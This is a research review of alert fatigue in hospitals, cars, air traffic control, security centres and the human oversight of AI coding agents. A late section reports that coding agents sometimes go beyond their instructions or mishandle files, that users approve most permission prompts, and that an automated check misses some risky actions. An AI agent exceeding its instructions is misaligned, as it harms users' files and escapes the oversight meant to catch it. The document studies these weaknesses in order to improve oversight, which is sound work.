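Many hospitals simply compare death rates before and after they introduce an alert, which can be misleading. *Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026) examined four English hospital groups that had introduced digital sepsis alerts. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell in all four, but the researchers could link a significant fall to the alerts in only one after accounting for changes in the patients and trends that had begun before the alerts.

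The interviews suggest that staff used such alerts more effectively on general wards than in intensive care, and where an emergency team was available day and night. Alerts also worked better when they were unobtrusive and staff did not have several other alert systems to deal with. Doctors who override most drug-safety alerts face intrusive alerts from several systems.

The size of the American results is therefore hard to interpret. *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) describes 11 hospitals that used Epic's Deterioration Index to alert rapid response teams. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The odds of death fell by 24%, or by 18% after adjusting for patients' risk, so part of the fall came from treating less severely ill patients. A before-and-after study of a sepsis model, also included in the 2026 review of clinical decision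 support, found a 17% relative fall in deaths after adjusting for seasons and earlier trends. Such adjustments make the comparison fairer, but they can't remove the effect of another improvement that began at the same time as the alerts.

Gallo and colleagues at Stanford studied the Deterioration Index without randomising patients. The index runs from 0 to 100. When a patient's score reached 65, the hospital alerted their nurse and doctor and told them to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive action. A patient who peaks at 64 is about as ill as one who peaks at 66, but only the second sets off an alert, so the researchers compared patients just above and just below the threshold, a method called regression discontinuity. The comparison includes everyone above the threshold, whether or not staff responded, so it avoids the main problem with the TREWS and DeepCARS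 studies.

Among about 960 patients within seven points of the threshold of 65, the alert reduced the share who needed a rapid response team, went to intensive care or had a cardiac arrest by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). Data from before the alert showed no such drop at 65, which supports the interpretation that the alert caused it. But the effect was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included patients more than nine points from the threshold. The result also applies only to patients with scores near 65. Those with much higher scores may have been too ill to benefit or may already have had their doctors' full attention.

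The estimated death rate fell by only 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from a 6.4-point fall to a 5.6-point rise. It is also unclear whether the fall in emergencies was a benefit. A nurse and doctor who have already met at the bedside may prevent a crisis, or they may just handle it without calling the rapid response team. Stanford researchers counted fewer transfers to intensive care as a success, whereas in the CONCERN trial more transfers accompanied fewer deaths. To tell which transfers helped, researchers would have to review whether each patient needed intensive care and how long they had waited for it.

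## Do collision and conflict warnings work in daily use?

Forward-collision warnings appear to prevent some rear-end crashes, but cars that also brake automatically prevent far more. Air traffic controllers receive many alerts that give them no new information, but they still usually keep aircraft apart. The evidence for both comes from records of ordinary driving and air traffic control shifts, which cover far more people than any experiment but rarely show what those people noticed or ignored.

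### Warnings with and without automatic braking

A forward-collision warning tells the driver that a crash with the vehicle ahead is imminent, but leaves the braking to the driver. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time. Two organisations have compared cars with and without these systems. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, published its first estimates from police reports in *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) and later updated them. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and the US government pool their data, published a study in 2022. The car news site Autoblog (2022) reports that the study drew on 12 million crashes in 13 states. Carscoops, another car news site, reports the main results.

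| Reduction in rear-end crashes | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| IIHS, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| PARTS, all crashes | 16% | 49% |
| PARTS, crashes with injuries | 19% | 53% |

Based on the PARTS figures, for every 100 crashes among cars with neither system, there would be 84 with the warning alone and 51 with both systems. Some warnings may come too late for drivers to recognise the hazard and brake, so these figures don't mean that drivers ignore most warnings.

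The newest PARTS study is much larger, covering 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) from MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership. Automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023, but versions designed to detect pedestrians reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by only 9% (MITRE, 2025). IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) reports that front crash prevention reduced rear-end crashes with other passenger vehicles by 53%, but with motorcycles by 41% and with larger trucks by 38%.

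Results for professional drivers are harder to interpret. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) compared crashes per mile at 62 trucking companies. Trucks with a collision warning had 22% fewer crashes of all kinds, and trucks with automatic braking had 12% fewer, than trucks with neither system. Automatic braking seems unlikely to be worse than a warning, so the gap may be due to chance or to differences between the companies and their routes. Differences between car owners could similarly distort the other comparisons.

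### Who buys the equipped cars?

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, compared police-reported crashes per insured vehicle year in 22 states for cars of the same model with and without an optional system. Comparing cars of the same model removes differences between models but not between owners. People who pay extra for a safety system may be more cautious than those who don't, or may drive more or less, and police reports don't record caution or mileage.

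The benefit of braking is much more certain than that of warnings alone, because a modest difference between owners could explain much of the reduction seen with warnings but little of the reduction seen with braking. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that people who chose the equipped cars would have had 10% fewer rear-end crashes anyway. The 16% reduction with a warning alone would then shrink to about 7% (0.84 / 0.90 = 0.93), while the 49% reduction with braking would shrink only to 43%.

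Researchers can allow for how much people drive by counting how often other vehicles hit them from behind. *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes* used this method, called quasi-induced exposure, to study pickup trucks. If equipped pickups hit the vehicle ahead 60 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, and the figure for unequipped pickups is 100, the estimated reduction is 40%, however far either group drives. But cautious drivers will still look better than careless ones. The method also exaggerates the benefit if automatic braking makes a pickup stop so sharply that the vehicle behind hits it. The researchers therefore also compared crashes per registered vehicle. Autoblog puts the reduction for equipped pickups at 43%.

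### Warnings that drivers turn off

Drivers turn off lane-departure warnings much more often than forward-collision warnings. When IIHS researchers checked cars at dealerships for a study published in 2017, front crash prevention was on in about nine out of ten, but lane warning or lane-keeping systems were on in only about half. Owners mostly complain that lane warnings are annoying. The system can't distinguish a drowsy driver drifting over the line from one who changes lanes on purpose without signalling, so many of its warnings are about things the driver already knows.

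Crash researchers usually know whether a car has a warning system but not whether it was on. If half of all drivers turn off a system that prevents 20% of the relevant crashes when it is on, a study will find a reduction of about 10%. That figure is right for predicting the system's effect on real roads, but it understates the effect for drivers who leave it on.

### Reminders to watch the road

Some cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to supervise. When these cars detect too little activity at the wheel, they remind the driver to pay attention, and the reminders escalate if the driver doesn't respond. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes two studies that followed drivers for a month.

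In one study, 14 people who had never used a system like Autopilot drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Roughly half the warnings came when the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Malay Mail (2024) reports that drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly prevented the warnings from escalating.

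The drivers learned the sequence of warnings and fitted other activities around it. They responded quickly and did what the alert required, so it does very well by the usual measures of compliance, but a driver can nudge the wheel without watching the road. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they are trained to think that this is what paying attention means.

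The other study followed 29 people who used Volvo's Pilot Assist with different versions of its software. One of the three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it, and its drivers did other things at the wheel about as much in the second half of the month as in the first. The researchers could not say whether the software caused the differences between groups. Neither study tested the same car with its reminders disabled, so the reminders may still have made drivers more attentive than they would have been without them.

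Drivers' opinions are more favourable. Electronic Design's *Study Finds Drivers Treat Partially Automated Vehicles as Self-Driving* describes a survey of owners in which some of those who had received reminders found them annoying, but the vast majority thought they were helpful and made them feel safer. Feeling safer could be a problem if it encourages people to look away.

### Did false alerts make controllers slower?

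Radar software gives air traffic controllers a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will soon be closer together than the rules allow. It predicts much less far ahead than the Conflict Probe described earlier. Controllers have heard false alerts for years, so the cry-wolf effect should be easy to find among them if it is common in skilled work.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, tested whether frequent false alerts make controllers respond less often or more slowly to true ones. They examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five US facilities and judged whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, how long that took, and whether the aircraft came too close to each other. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. At facilities where a larger share of alerts were false,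 controllers did not fail to respond to true alerts more often or respond more slowly, and aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

In *ATC Signaling Systems*, a review for the FAA, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) attribute this to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their task. Controllers also watch the traffic on their own displays, so they can usually check an alert at a glance or already know about the problem. The students in Manzey and colleagues' study also ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them.

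The results do not prove that controllers paid attention to the alerts, because a controller who ignored every alert but watched the traffic closely would produce the same radar tracks as one who also used the alerts. The comparison also covers only five facilities, and it would not have detected a slowdown from false alerts that was equal at all five.

### Alerts that tell controllers what they already know

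The FAA had already studied the problem after several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly to alerts. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched 607 conflict alerts with recordings of what controllers said to pilots and each other. Controllers gave no response to 62% of the alerts at centres that handle cruising aircraft, and to 44% at facilities that handle aircraft near airports. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they acted before the alert.

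Many alerts were too short to be useful. The researchers estimated that a controller, pilot and aircraft together need at least 20 seconds to react, but 31% of alerts at the centres lasted 12 seconds or less. Other alerts concerned military or training flights whose movements the controllers had arranged in advance. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were a nuisance, meaning the software worked as designed but controllers learned nothing useful from the alert. This is much higher than Wickens and colleagues' 47%, partly because it includes correct alerts about problems controllers were already handling.

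The estimate depends on which alerts count as useful. It combines alerts that controllers did not respond to with alerts that came after they had already responded. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (2008), by the same researchers, counts only alerts without a response as unnecessary and reports shares of 62% and 44%. Even those may include alerts that made a controller look, judge the situation safe and say nothing. When controllers gave a pilot traffic information only after the alert, they typically waited 78 seconds, which suggests they were watching how the situation developed. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not know what a controller knew when an alert appeared.

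They also judged the alerts by the 70% break-even point for reliability, which doesn't apply to a nuisance rate because reliability includes correct silences.

None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their full sample led to an official error, but the true error rate per alert could still be as high as about 1 in 500. A former controller interviewed for *A Handbook for Effective Signaling in Air Traffic Control* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2021) recalled hearing conflict and low-altitude alerts 100 times a day. At that pace, a rate of 1 in 500 would mean an error every five days.

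Ruskin and colleagues collected 370 incident reports that controllers had filed voluntarily between 2015 and 2020. One controller ignored a low-altitude warning about an aircraft at 6,000 feet, believing that this was the minimum for the route, which was actually 6,400 feet. The controller accepted responsibility but wrote that frequent erroneous warnings were desensitising. Alerts were more useful in these reports than in the FAA recordings. Where reports mentioned a conflict alert, the researchers judged that the controller had detected the problem in 97 cases and missed it in 88. They counted a problem as missed if the controller first recognised it after the alert. But people mostly report events that went wrong, so these counts are a poor guide to ordinary shifts.

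Controllers may respond differently when almost every alert is false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months, of which only two were true. Most of the others appeared because the software mistook two position signals from one aircraft for two aircraft. Of 26 controllers surveyed, 19 said they analysed these alerts before acknowledging them, and seven said they simply suppressed them. The researchers blame the high frequency of false alerts, but the system produced only about one alert a day, so it is more likely that controllers discounted the alerts than that they were overloaded by them. No incident followed, perhaps because other, more accurate alerts had warned the controllers earlier.

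### The alert before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) sets out the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. Conflict alerts were common in the control tower, and in the half-hour before the collision, one could be heard in the background of 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. All conflict alerts looked and sounded the same, however serious the conflict. A presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Wilson, 2026), lists desensitisation as a concern.

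About 6 seconds after the alert began and 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the airliner, then told them to pass behind it. The crew said they had an aircraft in sight, but a brief press of a microphone button in the helicopter had blocked most of the instruction. The controller did not give either crew the standard safety alert, which gives the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The NTSB concluded that such an alert could have allowed them to avoid the collision. The airliner's traffic alert sounded 19 seconds before impact, but its pilots were trained not to manoeuvre on that alert alone.

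A study of response rates would count this as a prompt response to a true alert. It would leave out the controller's workload, the blocked message and the quality of the instruction, which investigators reconstructed from recordings and interviews. Crash databases contain even less detail. WardsAuto reports that the PARTS researchers have left the question of whether a car's system activated before a crash to future work.

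Even the full investigation could not establish what the alert contributed. The controller recalled noticing the conflict while scanning the traffic himself. His assistant heard the alert while she was writing notes about helicopters, and the supervisor in the same room did not remember it.

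## What happens when security analysts and code reviewers face AI alerts all day?

Security analysts leave many of their alerts unexamined, and people who supervise AI coding agents approve nearly everything the agents ask to do. Both look like alert fatigue, but a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. To tell the difference, researchers need to know which alerts or requests were dangerous, and few studies of real work have that information.

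### An analyst's queue

A security operations centre collects alerts from software that watches an organisation's networks, computers and user accounts. A junior analyst looks at each alert first and either closes it or escalates it to a senior colleague. For example, logins to one account from Seattle and, less than two hours later, from Moscow might trigger an alert. A thief may have the password, or the owner may be using a virtual private network, which makes a computer appear to be somewhere else.

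Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that attacks are so rare among ordinary network events that even a very accurate detector will give mostly false alarms, as in the earlier worked example. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

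*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI. Teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and considered 83% false. That would leave about 760 true alerts a day, whereas if only 0.01% were true, there would be about one every two days. Perhaps many analysts call an alert true if it correctly reports something unusual, even if there was no attack.

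In interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues, published in 2022, security analysts felt that they made worse decisions under a constant stream of false alarms. Some coped by suppressing whole categories of alert or looking only at those the software rated severe. Analysts also learn to ignore types of alert that usually have a harmless local explanation. This discounting is reasonable until an attack sets off the same type of alert. Interviews can't show how often that happens, because analysts may never learn of the attacks they missed.

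Operators can't clear some alerts. Conklin and colleagues describe a submarine technician whose display would list a possible intrusion beside outdated printer software and faults the crew can't repair at sea. They propose holding back low-value alerts when the crew is busy, but have not tested the idea.

### An experiment with more and fewer false alarms

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a test with 52 people, recruited mainly from a university's computing courses and mailing lists. Each played a junior analyst and judged 50 login alarms like the one above, using a guide to typical travel times. One group had 25 true alarms and 25 false ones, and the other had 7 true and 43 false. The researchers define the false-alarm rate as the share of alarms that were false (1 − PPV), so the rates were 50% and 86%. Participants did not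 know the rate and received no feedback. The analysis left out one participant, who failed an attention check.

| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Judgements that were correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time taken (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Most of the drop in the second row comes from the larger share of false alarms in the 86% group, not from worse judgement. In the 50% group, the odds that an alarm was true were 1 to 1 before review and 4 to 1 among escalated alarms. The same skill applied to 7 true alarms and 43 false ones would also quadruple the odds, to 28 to 43, so 39% of escalated alarms would be true. The 86% group had a median of 33% and a mean of 42%.

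The 40% increase in time may have an equally simple cause. If people needed about 24 seconds to rule out a false alarm and 8 seconds to recognise a true one, the different mix of alarms would explain the increase. The researchers did not compare how long people spent on false and true alarms.

The groups did not differ significantly in how many true alarms they escalated, but with only seven true alarms in one group, this was a weak test. The session also took only about an hour, too short to show what happens over months. The researchers cite an earlier malicious-email experiment by Sawyer and Hancock, in which detection suffered only when 99% of cases were harmless. The share of harmless alerts in real queues can be well above that.

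### How AI screens the queue

Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of software that processes alerts before or while analysts see them. They divide the work into four stages.

The first is filtering, in which software learns from analysts' past decisions which alerts are probably harmless and removes them. One system, from a team led by a co-author of the survey, cut false alerts in company records by 53%.

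Next, the software ranks the remaining alerts, ideally by more than the severity the detector assigned. A strange login matters more on a computer that holds customer records than on a spare laptop, so a good ranking needs an up-to-date list of what each computer does, which many organisations may not have.

The third stage is grouping. An attack might begin with a deceptive email, continue with an odd login, and end with a large upload, and each alert could look minor by itself. Grouping the alerts can show how they are connected, and it leaves analysts with fewer decisions. The DeepCASE system groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. In its evaluation, this cut analysts' workload by about 90%.

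Finally, language models help analysts understand what they see. In one centre, 45 analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, or about seven per person per month. They mostly wanted help understanding commands or writing text, and seldom left a decision to the model. Microsoft tested its own security assistant in a randomised trial with 149 novices. They worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with the assistant, though they knew whether they had it.

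Most of this software has never been properly tested in a working centre. Nine of the 11 grouping systems that Ndichu and colleagues chose as representative relied on the same family of simulated attacks. The researchers found no public dataset suitable for a full test of ranking, which would need analysts' verdicts, records of their investigations and several months of data.

### Alerts that no person sees

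When a filter wrongly removes a true alert, the detector has caught the attack but nobody finds out. According to Ndichu and colleagues, the typical target for working systems is to lose fewer than 2% of true alerts.

Suppose 100 of a million alerts come from real attacks, and a filter removes 90% of all alerts and 2% of the true ones. Analysts now receive 100,000 alerts, of which 98 are true. The PPV has risen almost tenfold but is still only about 0.1%. The two lost true alerts are among the roughly 900,000 that the filter removed. Someone who checked a random 1,000 of these would have about a 1 in 450 chance of finding either, so the centre would learn almost nothing about its losses from an occasional spot check.

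A filter that learns from analysts' past decisions can also learn their mistakes. If they have been wrongly closing a certain type of alert, the filter will learn to remove it, and no analyst will get another chance to notice the error.

Even so, the filter may be worth using. A team that had time for only a third of its alerts and chose them at random would miss about 67 of the 100 true ones. Analysts don't choose at random, so they would probably miss fewer, but missing two because of a filter could still be much better than missing dozens for lack of time.

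### From thousands of alerts to a ranked list

Ranking alerts can reduce the burden on reviewers without removing any alerts. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, switched to ranking. Delphi checks up to 5 million figures a day on disease cases, hospital admissions and deaths, looking for outbreaks and data errors. The team first tried alerts for figures far from their recent average, and got tens of thousands a day.

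The reviewers abandoned the alerts and inspected charts by hand, guided by hunches and the news. They missed important events, especially in small regions. When they were using the alerts, they also had been unable to tell whether an uninteresting batch meant a quiet day or badly set thresholds.

The replacement scores each figure by how far it departs from the software's prediction and lists the largest departures first. Reviewers work down the list, compare each entry with related data, and stop when the entries no longer seem worth reviewing. In a three-month evaluation, they recorded events 54 times faster than when they inspected charts by hand, and about five times faster than with a bare version of the ranked list. The second comparison suggests that the filters, maps and other context in the finished system added to the speed gained from ranking.

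The evaluation did not compare ranking directly with alerts, because the reviewers had already given up on alerts. The team had only three reviewers, and nobody measured how many events they missed. A ranked list also has a threshold in practice, because each reviewer decides when to stop, and important events further down the list go unseen.

### Matching confidence to the cost of mistakes

Many security tools show a confidence score beside each alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, argue that analysts also need to know how high a score justifies escalation. That threshold depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is ten times as harmful, an analyst should escalate whenever the probability of an attack is at least 1/11, or about 9%. The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, so that,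 for example, about 30% of alerts with a score of 30% are real attacks.

Chowdhury and Tanvir applied three escalation rules to a public network traffic dataset, using two standard detection models. Each rule represented an analyst with a different display.

| Simulated display | Escalate at | Logistic regression: misses | Logistic regression: false alarms | Random forest: misses | Random forest: false alarms |
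|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated score | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| Calibrated score and recommendation | 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

With each model, the lowest threshold prevented over 20,000 misses but added 6,000 to 7,400 false alarms. If one miss counts as much as ten false alarms, the benefit far outweighs the harm. The uncalibrated score made results worse with only one of the models. With the other, it added just 109 misses and removed thousands of false alarms.

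No people took part in this test. Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed that an analyst who sees an uncalibrated score escalates an alert only when the score reaches 70%, and that an analyst who sees a recommendation always follows it. The results therefore show the effect of changing the threshold, and would be the same if software made every decision. As a safeguard for doubtful cases, the display also escalated any alert with a score between 45% and 55%, but this had no effect because the 9% rule already escalated those alerts.

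Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment to test how 25 students and 15 practitioners use the displays. Such tests matter because, in the earlier experiment on drone intrusion alerts, explanations made people more likely to abandon a correct judgement when the software was wrong.

### Do reviewers of AI-written code become less careful?

When a coding agent proposes a change to a program, called a pull request, a person can approve it, comment on it or ask for corrections. The reviewer has no alarm to answer, and the main danger is a fault that nobody points out. A reviewer who stopped looking closely would therefore be showing complacency rather than alert fatigue.

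*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub between January and July 2025. The average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second half. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

The researchers expected reviewers' language to deteriorate too, perhaps early enough to serve as a warning. They measured the variety of words in 10,104 comments, how predictable the words were, how often comments referred to specific code, and whether they contained questions or suggestions. None of the four measures declined significantly. Half the comments had 11 words or fewer, so there was little language to measure. When the researchers compared the comments' overall content, they did find that individual reviewers changed over time, but in different directions.

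However, reviewers did write less. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, used the same reviews and found that comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last. They interpret the fewer comments and more approvals as a sign of habituation. But a reviewer who approves a change usually has less to say about it, so better code would also produce both trends. The agents received updates during 2025, and neither paper measured the quality of the agents' code.

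Approval of human-written code in the same projects did not rise, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes did not get smaller, so size does not explain the higher approval either. Approval was also more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date, which counts against steady improvement in the agents as the whole explanation. But reviewers may approve more with experience because they have learned which of an agent's habits are harmless. Counting the faults later found in approved code would help show whether reviewers had become careless.

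### What a 97% approval rate means

Coding agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97% and suggests that many users approve by reflex.

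The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers are reading the prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and someone who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. OpenAI found that an automated reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approved 99.1% of the actions for which OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, needed permission.

People may also approve a dangerous command because they can't tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Another 80 reports involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

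In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely people checked an agent depended on their trust in it, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. Some of this variation is sensible, since a command that is easy to undo needs less attention.

Other behaviour suggests that users are still paying attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, although they may often do so because they want a different approach, not because they see a danger. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for problems.

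In a test environment, Anthropic replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command for each of 1,053 paid testers. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The decline is consistent with fatigue or habituation, but most testers approved the command even early on, so neither can be the main reason for the failures. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it randomized when each person saw the dangerous command. If the timing wasn't random, the people who saw the command late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

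In August 2026 Anthropic replaced most of these prompts by default, on several of its paid plans, with an automated check that blocks risky actions. The check stopped 937 of the 1,053 planted commands and missed only six that a tester had caught. It did less well in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In that test it also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

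As with a filter on security alerts, users see fewer requests but get no chance to stop a dangerous action that the software allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment doesn't show how well people would do this, because the testers knew they weren't working on a real system.

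## Which design rules does the literature recommend, and what supports each?

Guidance for control rooms, cockpits, cars and hospitals agrees that systems should give operators few alerts, make each one call for a response, and rank them by urgency. Expert committees based most of these rules on experience, and researchers tested some of them only later. The rule to send fewer alerts has the most evidence from daily use, but most of the hospitals that tried it would have struggled to detect a modest rise in missed hazards.

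### How many alarms can one operator handle?

The best-known numerical targets come from process industries such as oil refining and chemicals. They appear in the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles their targets for a single operator's console.

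| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an "alarm flood" | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
| Mix of priorities | 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | – |

An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target of one alarm per ten minutes assumes that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. The table draws on the third edition of EEMUA 191, which EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) has replaced.

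Emerson, which sells control systems, writes that such targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. It says an operator can manage at most 12 alarms an hour in the long run. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports a far higher rate at Esso, where investigators of an incident counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, or about 12 a minute.

Researchers at Louisiana State University later tested the targets on a pipeline simulator, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* Students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms in ten minutes, and slowed only at 20. Working refinery operators and pipeline controllers then spent an hour at each of several higher rates. They took about 19 seconds per alarm at 15 alarms in ten minutes and almost 26 seconds at 30, when a queue began to form. A queue is expected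 at that rate, because someone who needs 26 seconds per alarm can clear only 23 in ten minutes.

The researchers call the official targets conservative, but the participants had no other work, and the experiments measured how quickly people responded, not whether they would keep responding to alarms that were usually false. A real fault may also take much longer than 26 seconds to diagnose. The results support the upper limit for a short emergency better than they support any average for a whole shift.

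The targets in the IChemE table also don't cover how many dangerous conditions occurred without an alarm or what share of alarms were true, so a plant could meet every target by deleting useful alarms. Under the guidance, companies should combine any large redesign with a formal study of the plant's hazards, which partly guards against this.

Slaugenhaupt writes in *From managing to optimizing alarms* that effective alarms depend on making the right choices, not on reaching a specific count. The definition of an alarm in ISA-18.2 includes the need for a timely response, and Siemens (2021) concludes from this that an alarm should not exist if the operator doesn't have to do anything. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, adds in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that operators need enough time to carry out their response before the situation gets worse.

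### Rules for cockpits, cars and hospitals

In aviation, some of these rules are law. The US regulation on flight crew alerts in large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.1322, ranks alerts by how soon the crew must act. A warning requires an immediate response, a caution requires a later response, and an advisory may require one. Warnings are red and cautions are amber or yellow, and both must reach the crew through at least two senses. The regulation also requires designers to limit false and unnecessary alerts, but sets no maximum rate.

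In 1996, Neil Lerner and colleagues wrote guidelines for the US road safety agency that suggested keeping false alarms from imminent-crash warnings in cars below about one a week. If a driver needs the warning once in ten years and gets one false alarm a week, only about one warning in 520 would be true, a PPV of 0.2%. A system can therefore meet a limit on the number of false alarms even when almost all its warnings are false. Drivers may accept so many false alarms if they can see at a glance why the car warned them.

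Expert panels have tried to decide which drug alerts should interrupt doctors. Shobha Phansalkar and colleagues published a list of 15 drug interactions serious enough that software should always warn about them (2012) and a list of 33 for which it should not interrupt the doctor (2013). The panels reviewed evidence about the drugs but did not test how doctors would respond to software that followed the lists.

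Design rules for the sound of medical alarms have better experimental support. APSF's *Medical Alarms* describes "auditory icons", sounds that resemble what they monitor, such as a heartbeat for heart rate. People found them easier to learn and locate than standard beeps, and performed better with them in clinical simulations. The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, has supported them since 2020.

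Researchers know less about how staff use alerts in practice. Pan, Dowding and colleagues (2026), in *The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, reviewed 35 studies of monitors on ordinary hospital wards. The studies reported on 65,029 patients but only 323 clinicians, and fewer than a third examined what made the devices hard to use.

### Advice on AI teams and the EU's AI Act

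Much of the National Academies' 2022 advice on human–AI teams is based on experiments with older automation. The Academies expect AI that helps people understand a situation to be the most useful and to do the least harm when it fails. AI that carries out a whole task leaves people least prepared to take over. This favours alerts over full automation, but the Academies also warn that transparency helps only once something has drawn the person's attention to the system. An on-screen explanation therefore can't help an operator notice a hazard that the system has missed.

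Sometimes a person can't react fast enough for an alert to help. The committee gives the example of a system on US fighter aircraft that takes over the controls when the plane is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, though it may also encourage complacency. For situations with more time, the committee discusses letting operators choose how much the automation does. The few studies that compare this with automatic switching generally favour letting operators choose, but a busy operator may not have time to do so.

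Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses one concern of this research, the tendency to over-rely on AI output, which the law calls automation bias. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of this tendency. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must also enable these people to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system.

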